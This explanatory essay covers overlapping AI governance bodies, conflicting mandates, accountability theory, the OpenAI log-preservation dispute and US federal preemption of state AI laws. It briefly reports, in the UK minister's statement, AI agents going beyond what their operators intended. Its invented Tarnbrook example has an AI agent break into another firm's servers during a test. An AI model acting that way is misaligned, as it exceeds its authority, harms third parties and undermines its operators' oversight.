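# Overlapping AI governance bodies: conflicting mandates and who oversees the overseers

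## The bodies that govern AI and what accountability means

AI governance is the mix of laws, institutions and private arrangements that shape how companies and governments build and use artificial intelligence. No single authority runs it. Legislatures, ministers, treaty members and AI companies have set up separate bodies at different times and for different reasons, mostly without deciding which body should yield when two disagree. A company that offers one AI model in several countries may face a regulator in Brussels, a state court in the American Midwest and a government testing laboratory in London. These bodies also hold power, so they need oversight too.

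A body's mandate is the task and powers that a law, treaty, charter or contract gives it. Its jurisdiction is the territory, people or subjects over which it may use those powers. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), for example, has a mandate to keep unsafe medical devices off the American market. Its jurisdiction covers software that looks for tumours in X-rays but not a chatbot that writes poems. An overseer is any body that checks another body's conduct and can respond to what it finds.

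### Who can bind and who can only advise

Seven kinds of body now help govern AI. They differ most in whether they can give orders and whom they answer to.

| Kind of body | Example | Power | Answers to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dedicated AI regulator | EU AI Office | Binding | European Commission; EU courts can review its decisions |
| Older regulator with an AI task | US Food and Drug Administration | Binding | US health department and Congress |
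| Court | Wisconsin Supreme Court | Binding in the case and on lower courts | US Supreme Court, on federal questions |
| National AI institute | UK AI Security Institute | Advisory | A minister |
| International organisation | International Atomic Energy Agency | Binding on states that accept its inspections | Member states |
| Private auditor | Testing firm that an AI company hires | Advisory, unless a law or contract gives its report effect | Paying client |
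| Company trust | Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Binding inside the company | Nobody outside, beyond the terms of the company's charter |

The AI Office supervises the makers of general-purpose AI models, which can serve many different uses. Its enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, and *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes them as a series of escalating steps. The Office can demand documents. If those are not enough, it can evaluate the model itself, with access to the source code, and finally require the maker to restrict the model or withdraw it from the market. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can impose fines of up to 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for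 GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. It has few people for the harder steps. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) put the evaluation unit at 36 staff.

Several EU bodies can only advise. One is the Scientific Panel, whose 60 independent experts support the AI Office and the national authorities, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Advice can still carry legal weight. Christoph notes that a formal alert from the Panel about a large-scale risk is one of the grounds on which the Office may open an evaluation.

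Regulators that predate AI hold much of the binding power over it. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026), which compares six governance arrangements, reports that the FDA had authorised more than 1,250 medical devices that use machine learning by early 2025 and can recall any of them. The EU's AI law also relies partly on existing authorities. Finland divided enforcement among the regulators it already had, while Spain created a new agency. Sometimes an existing law applies to AI without a new mandate. *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that the Commission opened an investigation into the social network X in January 2026 under the Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms, after manipulated sexual images linked to X's AI tool Grok appeared there.

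Courts act only when somebody brings a case, but then they can bind everyone involved. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court considered COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend. The court let judges keep using it, but required written warnings about its limits and barred judges from letting the score determine a sentence. Rost points out that the court set these conditions without being able to verify the program's method, which the developer kept as a trade secret.

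National AI institutes have technical staff but almost no legal power. The UK AI Security Institute tests the most advanced models, which companies let it access voluntarily. Its American counterpart is part of the Commerce Department and is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget, and has stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026). In June, a US House committee advanced a bill that would establish the center in law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

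No global organisation has powers over AI companies like those of the AI Office. Japan, South Korea, the United States, the EU and others are working out shared testing methods through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, according to Christoph. People who want a stronger body often point to the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors verify what states do with nuclear material. Its Board of Governors can refer a violation to the UN Security Council, though Rost notes that the Board's June 2025 finding against Iran came years after the violations. The international bodies that deal with AI overlap and have no agreed ranking, a pattern that scholars call a regime complex.

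Private auditors are in an even weaker position, because the company being tested usually picks and pays them. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues that safety claims about AI rest entirely on companies' own evaluations or on vendors that the companies select. This is slightly overstated, because the British institute has tested some models before release, but even that testing depends on the companies' consent. Oversight can also come from inside a company, as at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, where a trust elects members of the board. The trustees have more leverage than any auditor, but their power comes from the company's own charter rather than from a legislature.

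### Accountability

"Accountability" often works as a compliment. Bovens, in *Two Concepts of Accountability*, separates this use, in which being accountable is a virtue, from a plainer one, in which accountability is an arrangement that either exists or does not. The plainer use is the one that helps in mapping institutions. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Mark Bovens, a Dutch professor of public administration, defines it as a relation between an actor and a forum. The forum may be a minister, a parliament, a court or even a journalist. The relation has three parts:

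- **Information.** The actor has a duty to tell the forum what it did and why.
- **Debate.** The forum can question the actor, both about the facts and about whether the conduct was legitimate.
- **Consequences.** The forum passes judgement, and the actor may suffer or benefit as a result. A fine counts, and so does a forced resignation or a ruined reputation.

Bovens argues that accountability requires the possibility of consequences, even if no one ever imposes them. Without that possibility, the actor is only providing information. Publishing documents is not enough either, because no one in particular has to read them or ask about them.

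In many of these relations, a principal delegates a task to an agent, along with the authority to carry it out, as a parliament does with a minister. The agent then accounts to the principal for the result. But Bovens warns against treating accountability and the principal-agent relation as the same thing. A court can call a minister to account without having delegated anything to him. The two also differ in private auditing, where the auditor's principal is the client, but the people who most need an honest report are outsiders who cannot dismiss the auditor.

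The UK AI Security Institute shows how the three parts work in practice. Information reaches Parliament through the government. In *Artificial intelligence update*, a statement to the House of Commons on 7 September 2026, the minister for AI, Narayan (2026), said that the length of the cyber tasks that leading models could reliably complete in the Institute's tests had doubled every five months since late 2024. The minister also described a series of incidents in which AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, had gone beyond what their operators intended. The Institute itself had reported at least one of these incidents. It also publishes its own findings, and the Prime Minister's office released a letter that the AI Security Institute (2026) had sent to the Prime Minister the day before.

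Debate takes place in Parliament's Science and Technology Committee. But Rost points out that nobody has to tell Parliament or the public when a company refuses to let the Institute test a model, so the committee may not know what to ask. Ministers hold nearly all the power to impose consequences. They created the Institute without a statute, and within 15 months they had narrowed its work from AI safety in general to national security, leaving out bias and discrimination. Nothing suggests that they meant this as a punishment, but it leaves little doubt that they could impose one. Members of Parliament can influence the Institute only by putting pressure on the minister.

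AI companies are barely accountable to the Institute, which cannot compel them to disclose anything, change a model or hold back a release. Bovens allows for forums that cannot impose sanctions themselves. An ombudsman or audit office, for example, exposes waste, and a parliament with real power then acts on the finding. The Institute could fill a similar role if some British body had the power to act on its test results, but a bill to make testing mandatory had not passed when Rost wrote in April 2026. Rost grades accountability in the British arrangement as "adequate". That single grade covers both the Institute's fairly good record of reporting to Parliament and the companies' freedom to refuse the Institute's requests, so it probably overstates how accountable the companies are.

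### Two meanings of "autonomous"

The term "autonomous institution" can mean an institution that is legally independent, so that no minister or company may direct its decisions, or one in which AI systems make the decisions. An institution can have either property without the other. A central bank may be independent and staffed entirely by people, and a ministry could use AI to run a benefits office and switch the AI off at will.

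The EU AI Office is neither legally independent nor AI-run. The European Commission (2024) placed it inside its department for communications networks, content and technology, and made it subject to that department's annual management plan. Legal form also doesn't settle how independent a body is in practice. ABC News describes the American center as an independent division of the Commerce Department, but in the same story two former officials say that a White House office recently asked the center's staff to report to it informally. "Legally independent" and "AI-run" are safer terms than "autonomous", which can mean either.

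AI-run oversight is still mostly a proposal. The most elaborate version is *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (Ruan, March 2026), a working paper that sketches more than sixty institutions through which AI agents would govern an economy of other AI agents.

### Four problems and one company

Ruan concedes that so many overseers would themselves need to be governed, and lists four unsolved problems under the heading "governance-of-governance". In a mandate conflict, obeying one body makes it impossible, costly or legally risky to obey another. Capture occurs when an overseer's decisions steadily shift towards the interests of those it oversees, against its mandate. The bootstrapping problem is finding a workable order in which to create institutions that depend on one another. The accountability regress is the series of overseers that results if each one needs another to oversee it.

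Ruan proposes to detect capture by measuring the gap between how a body enforces its rules and how its mandate says it should. The gap is a useful warning sign but not proof, because a regulator with too few staff will also enforce less than its mandate demands. The definition of capture therefore has to include in whose favor enforcement is bent. Ruan drew up the list with AI-run institutions in mind, but every item on it can also arise among bodies run by people.

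Tarnbrook, an invented company, develops a general-purpose model in California, offers it across the EU, and sells Wisconsin courts a tool, built on the same model, that estimates the risk of reoffending. During a test, one of its AI agents breaks into another firm's servers. Tarnbrook reports this in California, where a law called SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to report serious incidents. The EU's AI Office then asks for technical documents and source code, and could fine Tarnbrook for refusing. But Tarnbrook has been telling defendants in Wisconsin that its method is a trade secret, and its lawyers worry that any leak from the Office would destroy that claim. Tarnbrook faces a mandate conflict even though neither side has acted unreasonably.

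Tarnbrook hires a testing firm to reassure everyone and renews the contract each year. If the firm notices that clients leave after bad reports and begins to drop the tests Tarnbrook tends to fail, it is starting to be captured, even though no one has paid a bribe.

Tarnbrook also wants to sell the court tool in Europe, where it would probably count as high-risk. The EU has postponed its rules for such systems to December 2027, and the accompanying technical standards have been late more than once. Tarnbrook therefore faces the bootstrapping problem, because an assessor cannot test the tool against an unfinished standard, and a national authority cannot enforce anything until its government has named and staffed it.

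Then a defendant in Wisconsin asks who checked the testing firm. Tarnbrook could pay a second firm to review the first, but that raises the same question about the second firm. The Federation of American Scientists proposes that an independent clearinghouse accredit the evaluators, but the defendant could reasonably ask who checks the clearinghouse.

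## How mandates come into conflict

A mandate conflict begins when two bodies gain authority over the same conduct, often years apart and for unrelated reasons. Each then issues a demand, which may be a general rule, a court order or a request for documents. Problems arise only when the same party has to act on both demands. That party is usually a company, but it can also be a regulator, such as one that must publish its test results under one law and protect companies' secrets under another.

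Overlapping authority does no harm by itself. The hypothetical AI company Tarnbrook could answer to the EU AI Office and a dozen American states without trouble if they all required the same safety report.

### Empty and narrow overlaps

One way to compare two demands is to treat each as the set of all courses of action that would satisfy it. A company can obey both demands only by choosing a course of action that is in both sets.

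Suppose one body requires Tarnbrook to keep the records behind its court tool's risk scores for at least 180 days, and another requires it to delete them within a year. Tarnbrook can delete them at any time between day 180 and day 365. If the second body shortens its deadline to 190 days, Tarnbrook has only ten days to delete them, and a software fault that prevents deletion during those days will put it in breach. If the deadline is 30 days, Tarnbrook cannot comply with both requirements.

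Ruan's working paper on AI-run institutions names three types of conflict between jurisdictions, and each can be defined fairly exactly in terms of the sets. In a **strict incompatibility**, such as the 30-day deadline, the sets do not overlap. These cases are probably rare, because differing laws are incompatible only when they apply to the same model, data or decision, and a company can often split its service by territory. A company that runs one version of a chatbot in China and another in Europe may be able to satisfy both governments, at extra cost, even though *Who Governs the Machine?* (Kurtz and Krawiecka, 2026) calls the AI rules of the EU, the United States and China "fundamentally incompatible".

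In an **implementation-level tension**, the sets overlap, but the overlap is small and expensive to reach. Tarnbrook's dispute over its source code is an example. EU law obliges AI Office staff to keep what they receive confidential, so Tarnbrook could let the staff read the code in a secure room and still tell a Wisconsin court that its method is a trade secret. It would have to pay for the room and the lawyers, and accept some risk of a leak.

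In an **interpretation-dependent overlap**, nobody yet knows whether the sets overlap, because that depends on a legal text whose meaning no court or regulator has settled. For example, a woman in Lyon might ask Tarnbrook to erase her personal data while a safety regulator orders it to preserve the model that broke into another firm's servers. Tarnbrook can do both if the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, do not legally contain her data, but perhaps not if they do. European privacy regulators have said that whether a model contains personal data varies from model to model.

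The remedy depends on the type of conflict. Engineers can often relieve an implementation-level tension, but they cannot resolve a strict incompatibility, where someone has to withdraw or override a demand.

### The order to keep ChatGPT's logs

The New York Times sued OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, in December 2023 for using its articles without permission, and other news organisations brought similar suits. They also alleged that ChatGPT reproduces their articles for users. To prove this, they wanted the logs, which record what users typed and what ChatGPT answered. OpenAI kept tens of billions of conversations, but when a user deleted one, the company erased the record within 30 days.

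In January 2025 the publishers asked the federal court in New York to make OpenAI keep everything. The magistrate judge, Ona Wang, refused, but she asked whether OpenAI could separate or anonymise the chats that users wanted deleted, and if not, for a legal reason "why you can't, as opposed to why you would not". The publishers asked again in May, and she agreed. Her order of 13 May, in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation* (Wang, 2025), directed OpenAI to preserve all the output logs it would otherwise delete, including any that "numerous privacy laws and regulations" might require it to delete.

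The most important of those laws is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, of which Britain has its own version. Article 17 gives people a right to have their personal data erased, and Article 5 forbids companies from keeping it longer than their purpose requires. Fines for violating either article can reach 4 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover. A user in Lyon could therefore, at least on the face of it, require OpenAI to erase chats that a judge in New York had ordered it to keep.

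OpenAI asked Wang to reconsider, and she refused on 16 May. Wang reasoned that someone who had used ChatGPT to get around the Times's paywall might hear about the lawsuit and delete the evidence, so the deleted chats might differ from those OpenAI kept. OpenAI (2025) objected on 3 June that the publishers had no evidence of anyone doing this and had implicitly conceded that at least 99.994 percent of the data was irrelevant to their claims. The district judge, Sidney Stein, upheld the order on 26 June. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025), he called it a "permissible inference" that some users would delete chats because they had used ChatGPT to infringe copyright.

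European law played a small part in the case. The law firm analysis *OpenAI and the cross-border data dilemma* (Kennedys, 2025) reports that OpenAI raised the GDPR in its May motion. But Wang's ruling on that motion dealt with relevance and proportionality under American procedure, and OpenAI's June objection relied on American cases and rules. No European regulator was a party, and no one in the courtroom was responsible for reconciling the two bodies of law that applied to OpenAI.

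In *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (OpenAI, 2025), the company said the order covered users of ChatGPT's Free, Plus, Pro and Team versions, and most customers of its API, which lets other companies' software use its models. The order excluded Enterprise and Edu customers, and API customers whose contracts require OpenAI to store nothing. At a hearing on 27 May, Wang tried to reassure users that the order was "not forever", according to Bloomberg's *Judge Seeks to Allay OpenAI Privacy Concerns in Copyright Case* (2025). OpenAI put the preserved data in a separate system that only a small legal and security team could open. Asked on its own page whether the order violated the GDPR, OpenAI answered that it was complying "because we must follow the law", but did not specify which law.

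The parties agreed to end the duty. The *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (US District Court for the Southern District of New York, 2025), filed on 9 October, released OpenAI from preserving new logs as of 26 September, 136 days after the preservation order. OpenAI had to keep the logs it had already set aside, except those of requests from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. But it agreed to continue preserving logs from accounts linked to dozens of web domains that the publishers had listed, wherever the requests came from, and the list includes British and Spanish addresses.

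The case is better classed as an interpretation-dependent overlap than as the strict incompatibility some lawyers see. Campbell argues that preservation directly conflicted with Articles 5 and 17 and exposed OpenAI to fines, and Kennedys calls the conflict "structurally irreconcilable". The best reason to doubt this comes from the Kennedys analysis itself. Article 17 lets a company refuse erasure when it needs the data for legal claims, and European authorities have not settled whether claims in a foreign court count. If they do, OpenAI could lawfully have satisfied both sides by locking the chats away; otherwise, it had no lawful option once a European user asked for deletion.

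Even under the generous reading, OpenAI would not have been safe. The exception applies only where keeping the data is necessary for the claim, and OpenAI was telling the New York court that the deleted chats were useless as evidence. This was its best argument against the order, but it was also a good argument against OpenAI's defence in Europe.

A later dispute in the same lawsuit, over producing chat logs, was closer to an implementation-level tension. The publishers asked for 120 million logs. OpenAI offered 20 million with personal details removed, then resisted producing the full sample. In January 2026, Stein upheld an order to produce it. ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reports that he found Wang had adequately weighed users' privacy, given the smaller sample, the removal of identifying details and an existing protective order.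 A solution existed, but it took months to reach. OpenAI's first version of the sample, delivered in December 2025, contained more than 19 billion redactions, and Wang called the data "unusable".

The preservation order may also have been less effective than it appeared. The New York Times' *NYT Motion for Sanctions v. OpenAI July 9 2026* (2026) alleges that OpenAI kept deleting logs after May 2025 and therefore had to replace over a million of the 20 million conversations in the sample. This is one side's account, and the case was still awaiting a summary judgment ruling in early November, according to Rijo's *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (2026). If the allegation is right, European users lost some privacy and the publishers still did not get all the evidence the order was meant to preserve.

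### More bodies, more pairs

The ChatGPT case involved one court and one foreign privacy law. The number of possible conflicts grows faster than the number of bodies, because *n* bodies form *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs and any pair can clash. Ten bodies form 45 pairs, while sixty, roughly the number of institutions in Ruan's proposal, form 1,770.

The formula gives the maximum number of potential conflicts, but most of those pairs will never regulate the same conduct. The FDA and a body that supervises political advertising, for example, could work for decades without overlapping. If one pair in fifty shares a subject, ten bodies produce about one potential conflict and sixty produce about 35. That is still a steep rise, but giving the sixty bodies narrower tasks could reduce it.

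A long list of rules can also make conflict look greater than it is. In *Aiming for AI Interoperability*, Faveri, Shank and colleagues (2025) point to datasets of more than 200 American laws and regulations around AI and more than 1,400 AI-related standards, and say that companies are unsure which to follow. That uncertainty is a real problem, but many standards are voluntary, and a company that ignores a voluntary standard has broken no law.

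In another respect the pair count is too low, because three demands can be impossible to satisfy together even when any two are compatible. Suppose three regulators want Tarnbrook to store its incident logs in one place. The first accepts Ireland or Canada, the second Canada or Japan, and the third Japan or Ireland. Every pair can agree on a country, but no country suits all three, so checking the mandates two at a time would miss the conflict. Checking every group of three by hand is hardly practical, because sixty bodies form 34,220 such groups.

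### One company, several principals

Bodies can also interfere with each other without issuing contradictory orders. Economists call it common agency when several principals try to influence one agent, each with its own rewards and penalties. Douglas Bernheim and Michael Whinston analysed it in general form in 1986. Avinash Dixit, in *The Making of Economic Policy* (1996), applied the idea to government and found that principals who act separately tend to give the agent weaker incentives than they would jointly.

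A small example in the style of Dixit's model shows why. A safety regulator values each unit of Tarnbrook's testing at 90, and a privacy regulator values each unit of its data protection work at 90. The same engineers do both jobs, so more of one makes the other harder. The regulators see only results, which depend partly on luck, so a strong reward also loads Tarnbrook with risk, and somebody has to pay for that. Let *k* stand for the cost of this risk, and let *n* be the number of regulators. The net reward for a unit of either task is then:

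90 / (1 + *nk*)

If *k* is 1, a single regulator in charge of both tasks would offer 45 for each. If there are two regulators instead, the safety regulator offers 60 for testing but takes away 30 for each unit of data protection, partly because that work draws engineers away from testing. The privacy regulator does the reverse. Tarnbrook's net reward for either task is then 60 − 30 = 30, so it does less of both than it would under one regulator. If five regulators shared the two tasks, the net reward would fall to 15.

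Real regulators do not pay by the unit, and few would openly punish a company for good work in another regulator's field, but something similar can happen. In July 2026 The New York Times and the other publishers asked the New York court to sanction OpenAI, partly for deleting logs, though European law might have required some of those deletions. A legislature could forbid each regulator to penalise the other's task, which in the example would raise the net reward to 60. This is more than the 45 that a single regulator would choose, so Tarnbrook would carry more risk than the extra work is worth.

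The same pressures act on overseers. Jonathan Koppell, an American scholar of public administration, described the result in 2005 as "multiple accountabilities disorder". His case was ICANN, the non-profit organisation that coordinates the internet's domain names. Koppell separated five things people mean when they call an organisation accountable:

- it reveals what it does (transparency);
- it faces consequences (liability);
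- it does what its principal wants (controllability);
- it follows the rules (responsibility);
- it meets the needs of the people it serves (responsiveness).

An organisation that tries to be accountable in every sense may swing from one kind of accountability to another and satisfy nobody, as Koppell thought ICANN had done. This can happen when its audiences disagree about what it owes them, even if no laws contradict each other. The UK AI Security Institute could be vulnerable to this. Ministers expect it to follow their priorities and Parliament expects candour, while the companies that voluntarily let it test their models may expect discretion. A blunt public report might please Parliament but lead a company to withhold its next model from the Institute.

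### Legal tools for settling conflicts

The simplest legal tool for resolving such conflicts is ranking, in which one law or body prevails over another. American federal law, for example, can displace state law under the doctrine of preemption. Ranking requires a higher authority over both sides, and a court in New York and a privacy regulator in Dublin have no such authority in common.

Bodies of equal rank can let one of them, the **lead authority**, handle a case for the rest, as EU privacy regulators do in many cross-border cases. The company then deals mainly with one body, though the others may still disagree with the lead authority.

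**Comity** is a court's respect for another country's law when that law does not bind it. In its 1987 *Aérospatiale* decision, the US Supreme Court held that a French law against handing over evidence did not stop American courts from ordering it. Courts should still weigh how important the evidence is, how specific the request is, where the information originated, whether it is available some other way, and what each country has at stake. Kennedys notes that the court in the OpenAI case did not analyze these factors in detail. Such an analysis might well have helped European users, since an order to keep every log is very unspecific. It would not necessarily have freed OpenAI from the order, because the judges thought the deleted chats might contain evidence available nowhere else.

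A **blocking statute** forbids people to comply with certain foreign orders. Article 48 of the GDPR works somewhat like one. The European Data Protection Board's *Guidelines 02/2024 on Article 48 GDPR* (2025) explain that a foreign judgment requiring a company to transfer or disclose personal data is enforceable in the EU only if it rests on an international agreement. Hunton's *Data Transfers to Third Country Authorities* points out that, under the guidelines, a company may find another legal basis for a transfer, although the foreign request is not one in itself. Kennedys suggests that OpenAI arguably breached Article 48 merely by keeping the logs. That reading seems too broad, because the article concerns transfer and disclosure, and the May order required only preservation.

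Blocking statutes leave conflicts in place and can turn a doubtful overlap into a strict incompatibility. Governments pass them partly for that reason. A company that faces punishment at home has a stronger case when it asks a foreign court to relent, and the foreign government has a reason to negotiate a treaty.

Under **mutual recognition**, each body accepts the other's approval as good enough. If the EU and California recognised each other's safety tests, Tarnbrook could take one test and sell in both places. Faveri and colleagues want governments to go further with regulatory interoperability, which means designing their rules to overlap from the start. Both approaches suit tests and certificates, where the two sides want roughly the same thing. Neither would have helped OpenAI much, because a European regulator cannot treat keeping a chat under an American order as equivalent to deleting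 it.

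## Conflicts settled from above: federal and state AI rules in the United States

The United States has a higher authority over both sides of a conflict, which the court in New York and the privacy regulators in Europe lacked. Its Constitution makes valid federal law supreme, so a state law loses its force to the extent that it conflicts with a federal one. This rule, called preemption, should make disputes over state AI rules easy to settle when a federal law clearly conflicts with the state one. In the fight over Colorado's AI law, the two sides disagree about whether any federal law does.

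### How federal law displaces state law

Preemption takes three forms:

- **Express preemption.** Congress writes into a statute that states may not regulate a subject. The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978, for example, forbids states to regulate airlines' prices, routes and services.
- **Field preemption.** Congress regulates a subject so thoroughly that courts infer it left the states no room, even for compatible rules. Courts treat the radiation safety of nuclear power plants this way.
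- **Conflict preemption.** A state law clashes with a particular federal law, either because nobody can obey both (impossibility) or because the state law gets in the way of what Congress wanted to achieve (obstacle preemption).

Two Supreme Court cases show how impossibility preemption differs from obstacle preemption. In *PLIVA v. Mensing* (2011), federal law required makers of generic drugs to copy the brand-name drug's label, while state law required a stronger warning. No label could satisfy both, so federal law preempted the state duty. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), a carmaker could have complied with both federal and state law by installing airbags. But federal regulators had deliberately let carmakers choose among several kinds of restraint, and the Court held that a state-law duty to install airbags would defeat that purpose. Obstacle preemption can therefore override a state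 law even when a company could comply with both laws.

Congress can preempt state law by statute, and a federal agency can do so by binding regulation if Congress gave it the power. Courts settle disputes over preemption. The president cannot cancel a state law by executive order, and an agency's opinion that a state law is preempted does not settle the matter. In 2006, for example, the FDA declared in the introduction to a regulation that certain state lawsuits over drug warnings were preempted. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the Supreme Court refused to defer to that declaration, partly because the FDA had not let the states comment on it first.

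### Colorado's law and the order against it

Colorado's legislature passed its AI Act, SB 24-205, in May 2024. It covered AI systems used in decisions such as who gets a mortgage, a university place or a job. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser* summarises the main duty as taking reasonable care to prevent "algorithmic discrimination". The term included disparate impact, meaning a worse result for one group, such as women or an ethnic minority, even if nobody intended it.

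The law never took effect in that form. Legislators moved its start from February to 30 June 2026. In April, ArcaMax reported that they were preparing a third attempt to rewrite it, after criticism from the technology industry and groups that wanted AI regulated.

Supporters of a single national AI policy had already failed twice in Congress. Moriarty (2026) recounts in *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* that the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove from a pending bill a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws. An attempt to add the moratorium to a defence bill also failed.

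President Trump then signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025, instructing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He gave the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) 90 days to explain when its ban on deceptive business practices preempts state laws that require changes to "truthful outputs". He also told the Federal Communications Commission to consider a federal disclosure standard that would override conflicting state ones. According to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026), the Commerce Department had until 11 March to identify "onerous" state laws, and Colorado's was the only state AI law the order named.

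Trump also asked his advisers to draft a preemption statute for Congress, which suggests the White House knew the other measures might not be enough.

### What the Justice Department has done in court

The Attorney General created the AI Litigation Task Force on 9 January 2026 in a memo to all staff, *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (Justice Department, 2026). The Task Force may argue that a state law burdens interstate commerce or conflicts with federal law, among other grounds (Mondaq, *Navigating the Emerging Federal-State AI Showdown*, 2026). Creating it did not change any company's duties. The Commerce Department must first refer a state law, the Justice Department must then sue, and a court must grant an injunction, according to JD Supra's *Inside the DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force*.

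It is unclear whether the first big case followed that path. On 9 April xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued Colorado's attorney general on six constitutional grounds, and on 24 April the Justice Department (2026) moved to join on xAI's side. Its announcement quoted the heads of the Civil Rights and Civil Divisions but did not mention the Task Force. The department did not immediately respond when Axios asked whether the case was part of the review Trump had ordered.

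The Justice Department based its case on the Equal Protection Clause, which limits how states may treat people differently, rather than on preemption. *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* (Cooper, Weaver and colleagues) describes two arguments, that the law compelled developers to discriminate in order to even out results between groups and that it let them discriminate to promote diversity. If a court agreed, Colorado's law would fail because it violated the Constitution, whether or not any federal AI rule existed. A victory on this ground would therefore do little to show that federal agencies outrank states on AI.

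On 27 April the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado (2026) suspended the deadlines in the case and gave xAI 28 days to seek an injunction once Colorado had adopted final rules. Companies are safe from penalties for violations until 14 days after the court rules on that request. According to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026), xAI, the Justice Department and Colorado had jointly asked for the delay because the legislature might soon change the law. The judge did not decide whether the law was valid, so news reports that a court had blocked it are true only in a limited sense.

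The legislature repealed the 2024 act and replaced it with SB 26-189, which was enacted on 14 May and takes effect on 1 January 2027. PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* (2026) reports that the new law gives consumers new rights and requires disclosures about automated decisions. Only the state attorney general can enforce it, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. If each rejected applicant counted as one violation, 500 rejections could cost a company $10 million. But the April order also covers any replacement passed in the same session, so Colorado may be unable to collect penalties until well after 1 January.

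The Justice Department also supported xAI against Minnesota's ban on AI tools that make fake nude images of real people. Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026) reports that in August the department filed a statement of interest, which lets the government give its views without becoming a party. In the filing, the department cited Executive Order 14365 and objected that Minnesota's definition of intimate body parts was broader than the federal one and would cover an AI image of a shirtless man in a swimming pool. But a broader state ban does not necessarily conflict with federal law, because a company that blocks every image Minnesota forbids also blocks the smaller set covered by the federal definition.

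In both cases the department backed a lawsuit that xAI had already brought, and neither filing displaced a state law. The Colorado pause came by agreement, and Minnesota's ban took effect on 1 August as planned. According to *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse* (Dille, 2026), the department formed another AI group in November to coordinate its criminal and civil enforcement involving AI. Its earlier group challenges state laws, some of which also target AI misuse.

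### The FTC's theory of deception

The FTC released its proposed policy statement on 1 July 2026, almost four months late. It rests on Section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits "unfair or deceptive" business practices and, unlike the Airline Deregulation Act, contains no clause displacing state law. Law firms that advise AI companies, among them Steptoe, and Arnold & Porter, in *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026), have set out the argument in detail. It runs roughly as follows:

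1. AI companies tell customers, openly or by implication, that their systems aim for the best answer the technology allows. xAI, for example, markets Grok as a "truth-seeking AI companion".
2. Users believe this and rely on it. The FTC cites a finding that people accept AI output without checking it more than 90 percent of the time.
3. A company that deliberately steers its system towards some other goal, without telling users, therefore misleads them about something that matters to their decisions. That is deception under Section 5.
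4. The company's motive makes no difference, so a wish to obey state law is no defence.
5. Colorado's law can make AI companies liable for discriminatory results, including results that come from how customers use their products. This gives the companies a reason to steer.
6. A state cannot require what federal law forbids, so a state law that requires such deception is preempted.

Under the theory, steering does not include blocking illegal content, preventing cyberattacks, or honest mistakes caused by technical limits, according to Spencer Fane's *FTC Proposes New Policy on AI Accuracy* (2026).

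The evidence for the second step is weaker than it appears. People may skip checking because the question is trivial or because checking takes too long, and neither reason is evidence of what they think the system is designed to do. The bigger gap in the argument is between the last two steps. Even if Colorado gives a company a reason to adjust its output, the deception comes from not disclosing the adjustment, and Colorado does not require the company to keep it secret.

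The FTC also hedged its conclusion. Moriarty notes that the statement describes state law as "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme", but that the FTC did not find that any state law conflicts. The Federal Trade Commission (2026) applied the same phrase more directly to Colorado's law in its press announcement.

The Federal Trade Commission's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) appears to still be a proposal. Comments closed on 31 July, and the official record still listed it as proposed at the end of August. A final version would not bind companies or states as a regulation does, but it would show which cases the FTC wants to bring.

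### Objections to the FTC's authority and to its reading of Colorado's law

EPIC, a privacy research group in Washington, argues in its *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2026) that only Congress can preempt state AI laws, and that Congress has declined to do so. In March, before the proposal appeared, the technology policy think tank TechFreedom (2026) made a narrower argument that the text of Section 5 of the FTC Act preempts no state law, and that state laws against deception have long applied alongside it unless the two cannot coexist.

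TechFreedom's version of the authority objection is more convincing than EPIC's. Congress can let agencies preempt state law by regulation, so EPIC's rule is too broad, although a policy statement is not a regulation. Section 5 is itself an act of Congress, so a judge could find that a state law conflicts with it even if the FTC had never published anything. The objection does establish that the policy statement cannot change Colorado's law by itself, and Steptoe agrees that the statement preempts nothing. The FTC has at least asked for comments, which the FDA failed to do before *Wyeth*, but a court would still have to find the FTC's reasoning persuasive.

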